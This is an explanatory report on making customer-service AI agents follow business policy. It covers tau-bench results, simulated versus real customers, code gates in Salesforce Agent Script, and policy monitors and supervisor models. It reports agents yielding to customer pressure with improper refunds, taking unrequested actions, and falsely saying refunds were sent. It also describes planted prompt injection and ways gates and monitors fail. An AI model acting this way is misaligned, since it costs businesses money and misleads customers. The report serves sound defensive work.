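- Trust in the customer's word accounted for about 4%. The bank's system listed a dispute as under review, the customer claimed it had been approved, and agents paid out the credit.

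The last cause is the least common of the four but probably costs a business the most, because a dishonest customer can trigger it on purpose.

In Sierra's later update, GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of the tasks, with a pass^4 of 20.6%. It made fewer searches per task than GPT-5.2 (9.1 compared with 19.4), but targeted them better. Sierra found that strong agents search again when the conversation changes direction, while weak ones search only once, at the start. Many models also completed the required actions and then took one nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute in addition to ordering a replacement card.

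At the start of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run, ranked Qwen3.8 Max first with 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 with 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 with 50.5%. The best score has about doubled in the nine months since March, though some of the rise may come from the set-up. The banking tasks come with several methods for searching the documents, according to the documentation for the version of the test maintained by UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. The launch tests assigned each model one method, whereas Sierra's update let each model choose. Telecom scores rose from 49% to 99% in eleven months, so all of these figures are likely to be out of date within a year.

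Agents that speak on the phone do much worse than agents that write. *τ-Voice* uses 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks, of which GPT-5 passed 85% in text. Voice agents passed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. Most of the gap between GPT-5 in text and the best voice agent comes from reasoning, the intermediate steps that some models generate before they reply. A text model without reasoning scored about 54%, according to Sierra. Voice also adds errors, often at the start of a call. An agent that mishears one letter of a name can't find the account, and everything after that fails. A business that has tested its agent only in chat therefore knows little about how well the agent will follow the same policy on the phone.

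### Which rules agents break

An agent can fail a task without breaking a rule. If it gives up on a legitimate rebooking, for example, it fails the customer but doesn't cost the airline a refund. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined task failures and rule violations separately in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each of 26 airline tasks. An AI judge checked the conversations for four kinds of violation: unauthorised changes, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who try to get round the policy.

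Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in every model. The newest models broke rules much less often than the older ones, and serious violations were rare. In *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, the leaderboard for these tasks, the best agent completed 83.1% of them and broke none of the four rules in 98% of its runs, so most of its failures did not involve breaking these rules. The agent with the worst record kept all four rules in only 67% of its runs. If the best agent's 2% applied to a million conversations a year, 20,000 of them would include a violation. Test tasks probably contain more traps than ordinary requests do, so the real figure should be lower, but the benchmark doesn't measure how much lower.

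The models had improved less in consistency than in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues score an agent's consistency on each task from 0, when it succeeds half the time, to 1, when it always succeeds or always fails. An agent that passes a task in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on it. The agents on the leaderboard averaged between 0.31 and 0.77 over the 26 tasks. An agent can score high by failing consistently, and one scored 0.69 but completed only 32% of tasks.

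Many models also did worse when the testers reworded the instructions, though they coped well when a tool returned an error. So the shoe shop's refund test may not cover customers who write "the sole's come off" or "these are falling apart" if it uses only one wording.

Write calls matter most to whether a task succeeds. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon, 2025) compared agents' steps with correct ones. Each additional wrong write call cut the odds of success by up to 92% on airline tasks and 96% on retail tasks. A 92% cut in the odds would lower a 50% chance of success to about 7%. The result partly follows from the method, because τ-bench scores the database and only write calls change it. Still, it supports putting the strictest checks on write calls, since an agent can usually recover from a mistaken lookup by looking again.

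Models with similar overall scores can differ in how often they give in to pressure from customers. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for an exception to the policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores overall, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in and granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade about four times as often. Both models are old, but the comparison shows why a business should read the conversations behind a score, especially if it expects customers to press for exceptions.

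### Errors in the tests themselves

Kirgis and colleagues also reviewed all 50 original airline tasks and found faults in 25. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Cuadron and colleagues had already found 24 faulty tasks in an earlier audit, which Kirgis and colleagues discovered only after completing their own.

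Some of these faults penalised the behaviour the benchmark was meant to reward. In one type of fault, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy did not allow it to cancel, so the agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

Removing the faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies that the models averaged about 1.6% on the faulty half. Similarly, the best score on Princeton's leaderboards is 58.8% in *τ-bench (airline, original)*, which uses all 50 tasks, and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones.

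Sierra has since repaired the tasks, using audits by Amazon and corrections from Anthropic and others. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, counts more than 75 fixes to the 165 airline and retail tasks, so scores from before and after the repair are not comparable. Newer benchmarks also have faulty tasks, but their developers may catch them earlier. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which simulates emotional customers, a manual review before release led to corrections in 101 of the 580 tasks.

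Anyone can read τ-bench's tasks, which makes errors easier to find but also lets the answers leak. In December 2025 the Princeton team removed one type of agent from its leaderboard because the worked examples in its instructions came from the test itself. Leaks into a model's training data are harder to detect. A developer may unintentionally collect the tasks from the web, and the model may then do well on them without being as good at handling new customers' requests.

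Scores from small task sets are imprecise, even when every task is sound. With 26 tasks, each one is worth almost four points, and a score of 83% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way. In the December banking results, first and third place are 0.8 points apart, less than the value of one of the 97 tasks. Repeating the same tasks reduces the effect of luck within a run, but it doesn't measure how an agent would do on different tasks.

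Sierra, which owns the benchmark, sells customer-service agents. It benefits when ordinary models do badly on the test, because it offers to make them dependable. It also decides which tasks count as customer service. However, Sierra has published the code and tasks, accepted corrections from outsiders and reported unflattering results for models from every large developer. Outsiders can also run the benchmark themselves, as Artificial Analysis does. Sierra's ownership matters more for what the benchmark leaves out. The scores in this section are for language models in simple test set-ups, so a business can't use them to judge whether Sierra's finished product follows rules better than Meta's or Salesforce's.

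### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with people. In the study, 451 people played the customer in the 165 original retail and airline tasks, and 31 models then did the same. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

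The simulated customers made the agent's job easier than real people did. A person might open with "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a model would give a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. Of the messages people wrote, 29% were short and 15% were polite, compared with 1% and 49% for GPT-4o in the customer's role. When things went wrong, people complained, while models more often changed the subject politely and tried something else. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) calls this tendency "benevolence bias".

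Better models are not necessarily better at playing customers. Zhou and colleagues also tried to make GPT-5-mini a more realistic customer by describing real customers' habits in its instructions. Some of its habits became more lifelike, but its overall resemblance to real customers got worse. The agent succeeded less often with four models whose developers had trained them specifically to imitate people than it did with real people. Zhou and colleagues attributed this to the models' failure to follow their instructions.

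Participants also judged whether the agent had succeeded. Of the conversations that failed the database check, they judged 71% to be successes, and of those that passed, they judged 33% to be failures or only partial successes. The database check therefore can't stand in for customer satisfaction, or the other way round. Either can be wrong, since customers may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids, and some of the answer keys were wrong because the study used the benchmark before its repair.

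*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, based on GPT-4o, with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate on all the retail tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9% depending on which model played the customer. For the comparison with people, the researchers chose 18 tasks, spread evenly from those the agent had never passed in five simulated runs to those it had always passed. This selection set the agent's average success rate with simulated customers at 50%, compared with the 45.2% it achieved with Americans.

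The differences were larger when tasks were grouped by how often the agent had passed them in simulation. It succeeded with 30.8% of the Americans on tasks it had never passed in simulation, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had passed three times out of five. Some of this is probably chance, since an agent with a true success rate of 30% would fail five runs in a row about one time in six. Still, a business that used simulations to decide which requests to send to staff might choose the wrong ones.

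The agent also served some groups worse than others, succeeding with 50.6% of the white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of the Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among those aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Testing with a simulated customer who writes in uniform, standard English would not have revealed the gap.

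Both studies are limited because the participants were playing a part, with no money of their own at stake, and each study used one main agent. People who really want a refund may be more persistent or more careful.

Simulated customers also make mistakes, such as inventing an order number. Barres and colleagues found errors by the simulated customer in 40% of retail conversations, and in 12% the errors were serious enough to affect the result. In telecom, where the simulated phone limits what the customer can do, the figures were 16% and 6%. Shi and colleagues found serious errors in only four of 194 banking conversations. So when a test fails, someone should check whether the agent was at fault before changing its instructions.

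### How a business tests its own agent

A public benchmark can help a business choose a model, but it doesn't test the shoe shop's 30-day rule. The shop needs its own test cases, each with a correct final state. The table gives some invented examples.

| What the customer does | Correct result | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reports damage to a $120 pair on day 30 | One refund of $120 to the original card | The ordinary rule, at its limit |
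| Reports the same damage on day 31 | No refund | The limit itself |
| Reports damage to a $240 pair | No refund by the agent; handoff to staff | The $200 rule |
| Says that a manager has already approved a late refund | No refund | Claims the agent can't confirm |
| Asks for a late refund four times, more angrily each time | No refund | Pressure |
| Replies "maybe" when asked to confirm | No refund until a clear yes | The confirmation step |
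| Confirms, but the payment system is slow to respond | Exactly one refund | Repeated requests |

The shop needs enough test cases where a refund is due, because an agent that refused everyone would pass most of the tests in this table. It also has to connect the agent to a test copy of the payment system, or the tests will send real money.

Sierra's platform automates much of this work. *Simulations* describes three models: the agent, a simulated customer and a judge that grades the conversation. The platform generates test cases from the business's procedures, knowledge base, past coaching transcripts and conversation flows. The business can vary the customer's language, tone and ease with technology, run each case several times and save the cases for later. Developers can block a release if chosen tests fail. Sierra says its customers run more than 35,000 tests a day, but it doesn't say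 how many faults those tests catch or miss.

Automatically generated test cases can repeat outdated rules, which a busy shop could easily overlook. If an old document still gives the refund limit as 60 days, a test generated from it will mark late refunds as correct. For the rules that would cost it the most money if broken, the shop should write the test cases by hand from the approved policy.

An AI judge can assess whether an explanation was clear, which a database can't show. But Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 rated the agent as much more human-like and more worth using again than people did when grading the same conversations. For refunds, the shop can compare the payment records with the expected amounts and use the AI judge to assess tone.

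On Meta's platform, other software can also run the scored scenarios mentioned earlier. 360dialog lists commands for starting an evaluation, following its progress and fetching a summary or the details. The chain of 40 shoe shops could add these to the program that copies its policy to each number, and keep a branch's agent on the allowlist until it passes. Another command runs a single connector tool, so the chain can check the link to its payment system without a conversation. There is also a command that retrieves data on tool calls, which the chain needs to check the agent's actions as well as its replies.

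When the shop reruns its cases after changing its policy or model, it should compare the results case by case. A new model might raise the overall pass rate from 94% to 96% but fail the $240 case that the old one always passed. If the shop looked only at the average, it would see an improvement and miss that the agent now breaks its $200 rule.

People should still try the agent before release. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated customers for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The shop could ask testers of different ages and backgrounds to claim a refund in their own words, without showing them the wording of the test cases.

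Showing that serious errors are very rare takes far more tests than finding common errors. To be 95% confident that an agent gets fewer than one refund in 1,000 wrong, the shop would need about 3,000 varied test conversations without a mistake. At five customer messages per conversation and Meta's limit of about 500 test messages an hour, the tests would take about 30 hours. With 50 real refund requests a month, the shop would need five years to receive 3,000.

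## Which rules can be enforced by code?

The shoe shop can write "never refund before checking the order" into its agent's instructions. The model will usually look up the order first, but the refund tool is available from the start, so the model may sometimes call it before checking the order.

The shop could instead keep the refund tool off the list until the lookup has run. If the model generates a refund request anyway, the platform has no refund tool to run, so the refund can't come before the lookup. Code that controls access to a tool in this way is often called a gate.

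Code can also check a tool call before it reaches the payment system, or the shop can build the rule into that system, where it applies to everyone who uses it, including other agents and the shop's own staff. However, the payment system usually has no record of the chat, so it can't check whether the customer confirmed the refund. A business that relied on trained staff may never have built such rules into its systems. The airline tasks in τ²-bench have the same gap. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy tells the agent twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

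### Why Salesforce moved rules out of the prompt

In the earlier version of Salesforce's Agentforce, the model made every decision, from interpreting the request to choosing the next action. Salesforce's guide for software architects lists the problems this caused. The same request could lead to different actions, so a process that passed its tests could behave differently with customers. The agent kept no record of completed steps and sometimes sent customers back to one they had finished. Even simple exchanges took at least three calls to the model, which added cost and delay. A firm that had to show an auditor how it had handled a transaction could say little more than that the agent had decided.

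Thattai, who heads Agentforce, described a "prompt doom loop" to TechTarget, in which the model follows instructions less reliably as they become more complicated. Salesforce wrote elsewhere that an agent will follow such instructions 95% of the time, and that a 5% failure rate is unacceptable for order returns. The 95% figure seems more like an illustration than a measurement. If failures are independent, an agent that follows each of five instructions 95% of the time would follow all five in only about 77% of conversations.

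Salesforce had a reason to stress the old product's faults because it was promoting a new one. *Introducing Hybrid Reasoning with Agent Script* (Winkelmeyer, 2025) announced the replacement in October 2025, and Salesforce made it generally available in February 2026.

### How Agent Script divides the work

Agent Script is a language for describing an agent's behaviour in a text file, using logic instructions that run as code and prompt instructions that are text for the model. In an example from *Intro to Agent Script Language Fundamentals* (Shrivastava, 2026), if the script has an order number but no status, code looks up the order and stores the result. If the status is "shipped", code adds a sentence about it to the model's prompt. The model receives only the text whose conditions are met, so the shoe shop could leave out its refund instructions when an order is 45 days old.

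Salesforce's compiler turns the file into an Agent Graph, a plan of the steps and the conditions for moving between them. A program called the Atlas Reasoning Engine then works through the graph. It calls the model for steps that contain prompt text and runs the rest as code.

An agent consists of subagents, each of which handles one kind of job, such as returns. A subagent has three blocks:

- *before_reasoning* runs as code before the model receives anything. It suits checks that must always happen.
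- *reasoning* combines code with text for the model, and lists the actions the model may choose.
- *after_reasoning* runs as code once the model has responded. It can check results and send the conversation to another subagent.

The engine goes through this cycle when a conversation enters the subagent, after every tool call and on every new customer message.

Code can run an action itself, such as an order lookup, whether or not the model would have requested it. The script can also give an action an "available when" condition, and the engine removes the action from the model's list while that condition is false.

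A business can generate the code instead of writing it by hand. Kharrat and van Leuken, product managers at Salesforce, describe an editor that translates plain English, such as a 30-day return rule, into Agent Script. Somebody should check the result, as with other AI-written settings.

### Salesforce's bank transfer

Salesforce's guide includes an example of a transfer between two bank accounts. A variable called *validation_passed* starts as false, and the transfer action is available only when that variable is true.

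1. The agent collects the source account, the destination account and the amount. If one is missing, or the amount is zero or negative, the variable stays false and the agent asks again.
2. Code compares the amount with the transfer limit. If the amount is too high, the variable goes back to false. The model then offers to transfer the maximum, split the sum into several transfers or refer the customer to support.
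3. Code fetches the balance, unless it has already done so. If there isn't enough money, code calculates the shortfall and the model passes on the figures.
4. After every check has passed, the transfer action appears on the model's list. The script fills in both accounts and the amount from the stored values.

Having code fill in an action's values matters as much as having it approve the action. If the model supplied the amount, code could approve $100 and the model could then request $1,000. In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) built a collection of policy violations in which the agent always used a permitted tool, so a check on the tool's name alone would have missed all of them.

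The example still has weaknesses. The customer gives the details in the chat, so the model probably has to extract them and may get the amount wrong. The script ensures only that the amount sent matches the amount checked. A final confirmation would catch such an error, but the example doesn't include one. If the bank set the limit to cap how much a thief could take, the offer to split a large sum also defeats that limit, unless another rule caps the daily total.

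### The refund as code

The shoe shop could write its refund subagent along the same lines. This is pseudocode, so it leaves out some of Agent Script's syntax.

```
# Code: runs before the model receives anything
refund_allowed = False
if order_number is known:
    order = look_up(order_number, customer_phone)
    if order.amount_paid > 200:
        hand_off_to_staff()
    else if order.days_since_delivery <= 30
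            and confirmed_order == order_number
            and refund_sent == False:
        refund_allowed = True

# Text for the model
"Ask what is wrong with the shoes. If they arrived damaged,
 show the button that confirms the refund."

# Tool on the model's list
issue_refund: available when refund_allowed == True
    order, amount and card: copied from the order record
    afterwards: refund_sent = True
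```

For the $120 pair, the refund tool is unavailable when the conversation starts. The customer gives an order number and code finds the order. The model then shows a button reading "Refund $120 to your card". When the customer taps it, code stores the order number in *confirmed_order*, and the tool becomes available in the next cycle. Because the tap is the confirmation, no model has to judge whether a reply like "maybe" means yes. The agent can't refund $1,200 by mistake, because the amount comes from the order record. For a $240 pair, the tool never becomes available, and code sends the chat to staff.

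The code can't prevent a repeat refund in a later conversation, because the variable *refund_sent* lasts only for this one. The payment system should therefore also reject a second refund for the same order. The code can't verify the customer's claim of damage either.

### How a gate can fail

Salesforce's guide describes several mistakes that can leave such a gate open. One is letting the model set the gate's variable. Agent Script has a command that lets the model fill in variables from the conversation, which is useful for collecting an email address. If a developer used it for *confirmed_order*, the gate would again depend on the model's reading of the chat, and a persuasive customer might get through. Salesforce advises setting every gate variable in code.

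Repeated calls are another danger. The engine keeps an action on the list after it runs if its condition still holds, so the model can call it again in every cycle unless instructed to stop. Without *refund_sent*, the shop could pay the same customer several times.

A display option can also skip the later checks. Developers can mark an action's output as displayable. As soon as the model selects that output for display, the engine leaves the cycle without running *after_reasoning*. If the shop set *refund_sent* in that block, showing the customer a receipt would skip that line and allow a second refund. Salesforce recommends moving essential logic to the *before_reasoning* block of the next subagent.

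One customer message can set off several cycles, so a call in that block may run more than once. An unnecessary lookup does little harm, but a repeated write call could change the shop's records several times.

Salesforce's own examples can also mislead. Kharrat and van Leuken try to guarantee an exact legal disclaimer by putting it after a vertical bar, with a comment saying that the model can't rewrite it. But according to Shrivastava, text after a vertical bar goes into the model's prompt. If so, the model receives the disclaimer as an instruction and might reword it. A firm with a legal duty to show exact words should test this method before relying on it.

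An agent with one of these faults may behave correctly in most test conversations, so the shop needs test cases for each one. Salesforce's guide doesn't report how often agents built with Agent Script break a rule.

### Turning a written policy into checks

Several research groups have tried to derive checks from a policy document and apply them to an agent's tool calls.

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) describes **ToolGuard**, an IBM system that generates Python code to check an agent's tool calls against company rules. A language model first assigns each rule to the tools it governs and writes examples of requests that keep or break it. These examples become tests. A model then writes a function for each rule and revises it until the function passes the tests or the model runs out of attempts. When the agent calls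 a tool, the functions for that tool run first. If one finds a violation, it blocks the call and the agent receives an explanation.

Zwerdling and colleagues list three things a ToolGuard function can use: the values in the tool call, the chat history and data from read-only tools, such as the price of an order. The guarantee depends on the generated code being correct, and a model that misreads a rule can write the same mistake into both the function and its tests. The fully automatic version passed an average of 75% of the researchers' handwritten tests. ToolGuard also can't catch an action that the policy requires but the agent never attempts. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a component that adds ToolGuard to Langflow, a product for building agents.

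**Solver-based checks.** *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents* (Winston, Winston and Just, 2026) expresses the policy as logical constraints. Before a tool call runs, a language model extracts the relevant facts, such as the booking time, from the chat and the call. A program called Z3 then checks whether allowing the call is consistent with those facts and the policy. If it is, the call goes ahead; otherwise, the agent receives the conflicting constraints and gets up to three more attempts.

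The solver's logic is exact, but a model supplies the facts. If the model records a 40-day-old purchase as ten days old, the solver will apply the rules correctly and still approve a refund that should have been refused.

The rules themselves are also easy to get wrong. An automatic translation of the airline's policy contained a rule of the form

booked within 24 hours → cancellation allowed

This rule permits cancellation on the first day but doesn't forbid it afterwards. The solver could treat cancelling an older booking as allowed without contradicting any rule, so it approved calls that broke the policy. A human reader infers the missing "only if", but a translator has to write it down. Winston and colleagues corrected the rules by hand.

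With an agent based on GPT-4.1, the researchers' checks cut the share of wrong write calls from about half to 29%. The agent also made slightly fewer correct write calls, and its overall success rate barely changed. The researchers had used the benchmark itself to find and repair faulty rules, so the checks might do worse on a new policy.

**PCAS.** Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present a monitor first called PCAS and later renamed FORGE. It records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language for querying data. Simplified, the rule that an agent must look up an order before changing it is

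```
Deny(call) :- ChangesOrder(call, order), not OrderChecked(order)
```

The monitor denies a call that changes an order if the graph contains no lookup of that order, because Datalog treats a fact it can't derive as false. If a fact is missing and no constraint determines it, the solver may instead assign it whatever value makes the call legal.

Because the graph covers the whole conversation, rules can depend on earlier events. Under the retail policy, for example, refunds go to the original payment method or a gift card on the customer's account. The policy also locks an order after certain changes, so the agent can't change it again.

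Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no call the policy denies will run, provided that every relevant call passes through the monitor and the recorded facts are accurate. The first condition would fail if the shoe shop monitored its refund tool but not another tool that could issue vouchers. The second is hard to meet when a rule depends on what the customer meant. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) reports that the published airline policy searches messages for listed keywords, which can miss a customer who says the same thing in other words. The airline policy also accepts a confirmation from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even if the customer was agreeing to something else.

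On τ²-bench, the monitor denied 246 calls in 1,968 conversations, including 24 retail calls that had a problem with the refund's destination. Average success across three models rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks, though one model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, did slightly worse on both. Each decision typically took less than a millisecond, so delay is not a reason to omit such checks.

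Newer systems use even stricter logic. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses a policy in the proof language Lean. Agents without the guard made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, while agents with it made none. This result shows that the guard blocked the calls it was meant to block, but not that the Lean policy matches the original document, because the same Lean policy defined what counted as a violation. *Soteria* (2026) describes another such system. Its developers needed only a few hours to formalise each benchmark's policy, but later found rules that were wrong or missing.

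Estimates of how many rules code can enforce depend partly on who does the counting. Kang and colleagues class about two thirds of the airline's requirements as procedural, such as obtaining consent or looking something up first, and say that checks of a call's values alone can't enforce them. Palumbo and colleagues' monitor can, however, check the lookups and the order of steps in this group. In *PROBE* (2026), code checks 16 of 20 airline rules, but PROBE's developers built their own booking system and wrote its rules with checking in mind. A business can likewise make more of its rules enforceable by changing what it records, as the shoe shop does when it replaces a typed "yes" with a button.

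### Fixed paths or goals

Salesforce's architecture guide tells developers to "push logic to code by default" and to leave the model only what needs language or judgement. This advice is most convincing for payments, where the rules are clear and an auditor may want proof that every refund passed the same checks. Code also avoids the cost and delay of another call to the model.

Sierra gives its agents goals and guardrails rather than a flow, which is a path laid out in advance. Its *Defense in depth in the age of agents* criticises agents that follow flows because they still work on "if this, then that", even if customers can talk to them naturally. Sierra reserves code for rules that must always hold, such as never exposing full payment details.

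Sierra's approach works best for customers who don't fit the flow. Suppose a customer writes that the sole of her shoe has split, she needs the pair for a wedding on Saturday, and she'd accept another colour. A refund flow would collect her order number and offer her money back. An agent whose goal is to solve her problem could find a pair that arrives on Friday. The shop can't define a path for every such request, and it has to update each path it does define when the policy changes.

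Kharrat and van Leuken of Salesforce share this concern. They warn against scripting agents until they become "glorified chatbots", and expect a single script for 500 IT-support processes to be very hard to maintain. They recommend giving the model freedom at first, then using the logs to find where it struggles and adding code there. That is sensible for an agent that recommends shoes, but with refunds, the shop would have to lose money to find out which rules need code.

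The two companies' approaches are more alike than their slogans suggest, because a gate doesn't require a fixed path. "No refund before the order lookup" restricts one action, and the customer can still talk about the wedding first. Sierra uses gates too: it can withhold the tools that change an account until the agent has authenticated the customer. The companies disagree over how much of the rest of the conversation to script. Neither company bases its case on a trial of the same agent built both ways. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the agents chose their own route while the monitor checked their calls, and on average they completed more tasks than without the monitor. This is some evidence for combining strict gates with a free conversation, though the researchers didn't compare that combination with a fixed flow.

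For the shoe shop, the choice depends on the rule:

| Rule | Where it fits best | Why |
|---|---|---|
| No refund after 30 days | Code | The order system holds the delivery date. |
| Refund only to the original card | Code | The script can copy the card from the order. |
| Close the ticket only after the payment succeeds | A fixed sequence in code | The steps never vary, and a skipped one leaves the customer without money. |
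| Refund only after the customer confirms | Code with a button, otherwise a model | Somebody has to interpret a typed reply. |
| Offer an exchange before a refund | An instruction to the model | The right moment varies, and a lapse costs little. |
| Refund only damaged goods | A model or staff | No system records the condition of the shoes. |

### What code can't catch

Sierra concedes that its coded checks "only fire on what's been explicitly defined". Even if each rule is correct, the set can miss something. Suppose a customer buys two pairs at $150 each in separate orders and claims that both arrived damaged. Each refund is below $200, so the code approves both and the shop pays $300 without involving staff. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) describes failures of this kind, in which every step passes its own check but the steps together break the policy. Once the shop has thought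 of the problem, it can easily add code that totals a customer's refunds over the past month and compares the sum with $200.

Other rules depend on facts that no system holds. An airline may allow an insured customer to cancel because of illness. Code can check that the customer has insurance and gave illness as the reason, but not that the customer is ill. The shoe shop could require a photo before the refund tool appears. Code could then confirm that the customer sent a photo, but a model or a person would have to judge whether it showed a split sole and whether the shoe was the one the shop sold.

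A gate on a tool also leaves the agent's words unchecked. Without the refund tool, the model can still write "your refund is on its way". Palumbo and colleagues found this limit when testing their monitor against malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. With their own policy and a built-in defence that repeats the user's request, only 0.2% of attacks succeeded, all through the agent's final reply, which the monitor didn't check.

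## Can a second AI model catch what the first gets wrong?

The shoe shop's refund code works well when customers confirm with a button. If a customer types "I suppose so" instead, something has to judge whether that means yes. The agent's own model can do this, but it also generates the refund request. A supervisor model provides a separate check. The platform sends it the policy, the conversation and the proposed reply or tool call, then acts on its verdict. The supervisor may be the agent's model with different instructions.

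### One message through Sierra's layers

Sierra describes four layers of protection: content from the business's documents, written rules, supervisors and deterministic guards. Suppose a customer writes to the shoe shop, "The sole has split, and your manager said I could have my money back." In Sierra's design, the message would go through these steps:

1. A supervisor screens the message for attempts to manipulate the agent. The claim about the manager could be true, so the message probably passes.
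2. The agent retrieves the shop's return policy. The weakness here is that the same search can also bring in instructions that someone has planted in a document.
3. The agent applies the shop's written rules, such as "ignore approvals that don't appear in the order record". These rules share a prompt with the customer's message, and an insistent customer can draw the model's attention away from them.
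4. A second supervisor reviews the proposed reply. It can catch subtleties that fixed rules miss, but it is also a language model and has some of the limitations it is meant to detect.
5. A deterministic guard scans the reply for sensitive data, such as a card number. Customers can't argue with code, but it covers only the cases that someone has defined.

Sierra argues for this design on the grounds that one layer can catch what another misses. That works only if the layers fail on different messages. If the story about the manager gets past both the agent and the second supervisor, the shop is no better protected than it would be with one layer.

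According to Sierra's *From LLMs to enterprise-grade agents*, each agent has several supervisors, which use different language models depending on their task. The supervisors audit actions as well as replies. On high-risk topics, a supervisor can switch from observing to intercepting. If a correction would change the meaning of a reply or take too long, the supervisor can pass the conversation to someone else or end it.

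Sierra also varies how strictly agents must follow different instructions. It is strictest about attacks and illegal activities. It allows more leeway on standard procedures, where the agent should keep to the spirit of the policy and needn't, for example, keep demanding an order number from a frustrated customer. The shoe shop might want that flexibility for order numbers but not for its 30-day limit, so it would need to know how strictly Sierra's supervisors apply each rule. Sierra says it aims for "bounded error rates" rather than perfect adherence, but it doesn't give the rates its agents achieve.

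### What other platforms review

Google Cloud lets a business write a policy in plain language and have a model check the customer's messages, the agent's replies or both. Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* lists the defaults. The check reads only the last ten messages, so it could miss a customer's opening remark that the shoes had been fine for three weeks. It also skips short utterances, which might include the "yes" or "maybe" that decides whether a refund can go ahead. The check uses the parent agent's model unless the business chooses another.

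Google also offers supervisor agents for specific faults. One looks for missed tool calls, where the agent should have used a tool and didn't, according to Google Cloud's *Guardrails*. It could flag an agent that promised a refund without requesting one. By default, though, supervisors don't delay the agent, so its reply can reach the customer before the assessment is complete.

Decagon's supervisor model reviews every message before the customer gets it and can revise a reply that has no basis in the information supplied to the agent. *Designing layered guardrails for reliable AI agents* (Bae, 2025) also describes another model that looks for customers with bad intentions while the agent composes its reply, and can hold back certain actions. ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, also checks each reply against the business's rules. It advises putting the most important rules in both the agent's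 prompt and a separate check. Its pre-built checks are off by default, so a business that upgrades gets no protection from them until it turns them on.

Salesforce checks a model's responses for toxic language, signs of manipulation and inconsistent content, according to heise online's *Salesforce*. A polite, consistent reply that grants a refund on day 45 could pass all three checks.

Platforms also differ in what they do when the checking model is unavailable. Algolia, which sells search software and tools for building agents, lets the content through so that an outage doesn't stop the agent. Google lets the business choose. Letting unchecked replies through is reasonable for an agent that recommends shoes, but for refunds a shop would be safer blocking the tool call and sending the customer to staff.

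Most of these features review what an agent is about to say. A business whose agent can move money needs a supervisor that also reviews write calls. "Every response is checked" doesn't necessarily mean that write calls are checked too.

### Why the supervisor has to read the conversation

An agent could make the same tool call, to refund $120 to the same card for the same order, whether the customer wrote "yes, go ahead" or "let me think about it". A checker that sees only the call must treat both cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong. A more capable model wouldn't help, because the call doesn't include the customer's reply.

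Kang and colleagues class 29 of the 43 requirements in τ-bench's airline policy, about two thirds, as procedural. By their labels, ten of the 29 need only an earlier lookup, which code can check if the platform keeps a record. The other 19 depend at least partly on what someone said, such as the customer's reason for cancelling or whether the agent offered insurance. So about 44% of this policy's requirements, rather than two thirds, need a checker that can read the conversation.

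A check of the outcome alone can miss many procedural failures. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 tasks in banking, insurance, healthcare and other regulated fields. The agents reached the right outcome in 69% of 840 runs, but reached it and met every procedural requirement in only 14%. In one example, two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. The bank's records would look the same in both cases.

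The benchmark is strict, because one failed item, however minor, fails the whole procedure. A language model also does part of the grading. But by default, the benchmark's software prevents the agent from submitting anything before the customer has confirmed it, and the conversations still contained many other mistakes.

### PolicyGuard: a check before each write call

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuard is the most detailed test of a supervisor for this kind of work. Before the test, a language model turns the policy into a checklist for each tool that can change something. During a conversation, read calls go through unchecked. When the agent generates a write call, the supervisor receives the call, the policy, the checklist and the conversation. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then either passes the call or blocks it and sends the agent one to three sentences on what is missing.

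In the shoe shop, the supervisor might mark the order lookup and the 30-day limit as met but the customer's confirmation as not met. It would block the refund and tell the agent to ask whether the customer wants $120 back on the original card. Its instructions are to trust only facts that a tool has confirmed, so an unnamed manager's word wouldn't count.

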